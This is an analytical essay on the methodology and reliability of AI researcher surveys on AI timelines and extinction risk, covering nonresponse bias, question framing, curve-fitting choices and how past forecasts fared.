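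Another reply is that the invitation was vague, so most people did not know the topic when they decided whether to respond. This rules out the crudest kind of selection. But the emails gave the researchers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had been widely reported, so some recipients could have guessed the topic. Dietterich knew of the earlier rounds, since his complaint began "As in previous years". In 2022 Grace tried different logos, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and the response rate stayed at 8–9% before reminders. She notes that this was not a careful experiment. Even an equal response rate would not rule out selection, since a logo could attract some people and put off as many others.

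AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented, but argues that they are few. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and almost all safety researchers should be in that group. Even if everyone in the group gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, removing them all would lower the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance from 38% to 31%, and the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 53%. The median would stay at 5%.

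Conversely, some people stay away because they dislike the survey. In 2024 Grace gave nonrespondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace writes that this tiny informal poll suggested such motives could account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, but she considers that unlikely. Even if they did, and all of those people would have answered below 5%, the true share giving at least 5% would still be about 53%.

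Grace's best argument is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave the same 5% median on the extinction questions. People who have thought so little about smarter-than-human machines probably did not join the survey to warn about them, so this is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the median.

It doesn't rule out milder selection, because people can find the topic silly or vaguely worrying without having thought much about it. The median can also hide differences between groups. About a fifth of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%, so two groups can both have a median of 5% even if the proportions giving at least 5% differ by well over ten percentage points.

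A separate survey gives some reason for caution. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, whereas every published ESPAI round has found 5%. Opinions may have been different in 2019, but the two teams surveyed much the same community.

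### Do higher response rates help?

AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate as typical or better for a survey of this kind. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was only about 10%. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents than ESPAI but a response rate of 4%.

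The difference in response rates matters less than it seems to. By the formula for nonresponse bias, the bias is only 13% larger when 96% of people don't respond than when 85% don't, if respondents and nonrespondents differ by the same amount in both cases. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies found that a survey's response rate alone poorly predicts its nonresponse bias. A better reason to trust ESPAI is that its researchers checked who was missing. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues report no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias.

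A high response rate can be misleading, as an older survey shows. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got responses from 31% of all the people they contacted.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
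| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The first two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted, so they knew who was asking. They responded far more often than the other groups and were far more worried. The combined mean was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, would reduce it to about 12%.

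Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who find the whole idea confused would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference, told them: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They therefore picked 28 nonrespondents at random from the philosophy and most-cited groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues had, and the third gave a date after the philosophy group's median but before its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, but acknowledged that the sample was too small to judge confidently. The other 25 did not reply, and people who reply to a personal appeal may not resemble people like Dreyfus.

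The method is sound and would need few answers. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond in 2023, only about 21% of the nonrespondents would give at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 38% of the respondents. Answers from 200 randomly chosen nonrespondents would have a margin of error of at most 7 points, small enough to distinguish those two figures, provided that nearly everyone chosen agreed to answer.

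## How much do AI researchers' forecasts depend on the question and the analysis?

Even if every invited researcher had answered the 2023 survey, the forecast of when machines will outperform people would have depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues worded the question and combined the answers. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else, but some differences in wording moved the date by several decades.

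### Tasks or occupations

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are almost the same. HLMI is about tasks, while FAOL means machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work such as jury duty, where being human is an advantage in itself. Since an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complex task, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later. The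 gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have taken FAOL to require that employers actually adopt the machines.

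The instruction to assume no serious disruption to science can't explain much of the gap. The median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it 2%. If the two events are the same and the instruction explains the whole gap, respondents would have had to think a serious disruption to science within 20 years was at least 93% likely.

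Thinking about particular jobs is a more plausible cause, because elsewhere in the survey people also seem to give later dates when they have a specific hard task in mind than when they consider all tasks at once. The combined forecast for solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem was about 2050, three years after the forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI includes solving such problems. The dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later still.

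Misreading the question probably contributes too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly excluded deployment. Language models drafted most of that text, but human researchers checked it and had more time than someone filling in a 16-minute survey.

Publications that cite the 2023 survey rarely report the gap between its forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 publications that cite the results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

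### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person got the same framing throughout. These are the median answers, before any processing:

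| Framing | Respondents were given | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Fixed years | 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Fixed years | 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |

Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically said in 20 years, but those asked how likely it was within 20 years typically said 30%. After curve-fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group (the fixed-probabilities framing) and 34 years away for the second (the fixed-years framing). Nobody knows which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give them equal weight, which produces the published figure of 24 years, or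 2047.

In the table, the longest period is 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues reasonably kept it so that results would stay comparable across surveys. As a result, the last fixed-years answers for HLMI and FAOL can't be compared directly. The mistake doesn't explain the gap between them, though, since respondents gave FAOL a much lower probability even with ten more years.

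The fixed-years framing usually gives later dates, but not for every task. Levermore (2023) sampled ten tasks from the 2016 survey and found that this framing gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

These framing effects cancel in comparisons between surveys if they stay constant. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). Even the framing that produced the later HLMI forecast gave 34 years, less than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The survey is therefore much better evidence for the shift in researchers' expectations than for any particular date.

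### Three questions about extinction

Wording affected the answers about catastrophe less. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
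|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are similar but not entirely consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. But its median estimate was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

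The question format also mattered. When respondents divided 100% among five possible outcomes of HLMI, they gave "extremely bad" a mean of only 9%. This question assumed that HLMI will exist, which should have made the figure higher, if anything.

It is also unclear which outcome the 5% refers to. Katja Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment or other disasters, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead. Some respondents mentioned such risks in their written comments.

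In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. One group got an ordinary question. The other first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, about the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% median would mean very little.

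Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too had meant tiny numbers. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave about the same probabilities as those who had not, or somewhat higher ones, even though they had probably come across other rare risks in the meantime. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and it isn't clear that the lower answers are more reliable.

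Her first two points are strong evidence that few respondents meant one in a million, but they don't show how firmly respondents hold the figure of 5%. The argument about people who had thought more is weaker, since worry may have led them to think about it. All the ESPAI questions ask for a percentage and none gives examples of rare events, so the similar answers don't rule out an error that affects every version. Giving the lightning example to a random half of the next survey's respondents would test this cheaply.

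### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues calculated the forecast of 2047 in several steps, rather than by averaging years that respondents wrote down, and each step can introduce processing error.

The researchers first cleaned the data, excluding at most 8% of respondents' 17,793 answers about when a milestone would be reached. In 568 cases the answer was incomplete, and in 555 the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because an event that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. If someone wrote "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They replaced "never" with 100 million years.

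They also removed 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, but only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably divided 100% among the periods. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% after that should answer 20% within 10 years and 50% within 20, but might enter 20%, 30% and 50%. Those numbers rise, so the answer would stay in the data unless the person gave falling probabilities on another question. This mistake makes a forecast too late, and could explain some of the difference between the framings.

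Each remaining answer consists of three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a curve to these points to get a probability for every year. They used the gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, and chose the parameters that minimize

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's three probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the corresponding numbers of years, and F(t) is the curve's probability that the event happens within t years. A curve with two parameters can pass through any two such points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found very poor fits in more than 15% of cases. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that respondent's answers gave 99.98%.

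Finally, the researchers averaged the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The published date is the year when this mean reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because responses of "never" raise the mean of the raw answers for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, but a minority can still have a large influence. The published forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, 14 years after the survey, whereas the median respondent who was asked when the chance would reach 10% said 40 years. A few people pulled the mean up by giving high probabilities for the near future. People who consider FAOL impossible or extremely distant pull the mean down for later dates, so in Adamczewski's recalculation it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

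### A different analysis gives 2073

Adamczewski made three changes to the calculation. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
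| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date for FAOL is 2110 instead of the published 2116, a trivial difference next to the others.

The better curves hardly changed the combined result, despite the poor individual fits. Pooling the questions accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, since Adamczewski's methods give 50% dates very similar to the published ones when he analyzes each question separately. Using the median mainly affects the ends of the forecast, which is why the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the forecast for HLMI alone, even though half its weight comes from the later FAOL answers.

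Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He considers the mean reasonable too, and chose the median because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, fails on these data because many curves reach practically 0% or 100%, and a single such value can determine the result.

He is moderately confident about pooling. He argues that readers will remember one number anyway, and that publishing two lets them choose the one they like. Grace and colleagues already pool the two framings, so they don't object in principle to averaging inconsistent answers. But if many respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, pooling mixes in answers to a question that nobody meant to ask. The figure of 2073 is best understood as showing how far a defensible choice can move the result, not as a correction of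 2047.

Adamczewski's best suggestion is to stop reporting a single year. He would instead report that respondents consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103, and show how much they disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents put the probability below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Even if the survey measured researchers' beliefs perfectly, we still wouldn't know when machines will do all human work. Using the survey to predict that date is a specification error unless those beliefs are a good guide to the future. Some of the researchers' earlier forecasts are now old enough to check.

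In February 2023, Levermore scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them, and estimated that respondents had expected about nine by then. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts scored 0.21. The score would have been worse if the respondents' expected times for every task had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

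The researchers predicted the overall pace of progress well, but individual tasks less well. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks that the median respondent had thought at least 50% likely by then, including winning at poker and answering factual questions. It had also achieved six of the other 24, such as writing simple Python code. Progress had been faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

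The scoring also has errors. Levermore rounded probabilities down when a date fell between two of a respondent's points, which made the researchers look somewhat worse. Some of his verdicts are debatable, such as his decision, three months after the release of ChatGPT, that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks. He also cautioned that accuracy over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over several decades.

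### The unsolved mathematical problem

In the 2023 survey, the task AI was expected to achieve last was solving one of a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening within 27 years, or by about 2050, but it happened in less than three years.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an internal system that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The proof, published with a computer-checkable version, settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had set the system to work on all six remaining problems, and as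 many as 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

This fits the question's wording closely, including its list of problems. The main doubt concerns human input. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI tools, including one of OpenAI's. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it became public, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their sessions had helped improve its models. Even so, learning from earlier work is different from getting help with the task, and human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas. The question asked only when the task would be feasible, meaning a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, so the forecast event probably occurred before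 the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 matches the question less exactly, because the question excluded human input. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the search himself, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

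One early event does not refute a forecast that gave 50% by 2050, since such a forecast also allows some chance of success within three years. A fair test would score all 39 tasks from 2023, not just the most striking miss, and would include the robotics tasks, where the 2016 respondents had been too optimistic. Still, the size of this miss is a reason to distrust the survey's long-range dates. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every human task about three years before they could solve a mathematical problem like this one, but machines solved the problem first and still cannot do everything else.
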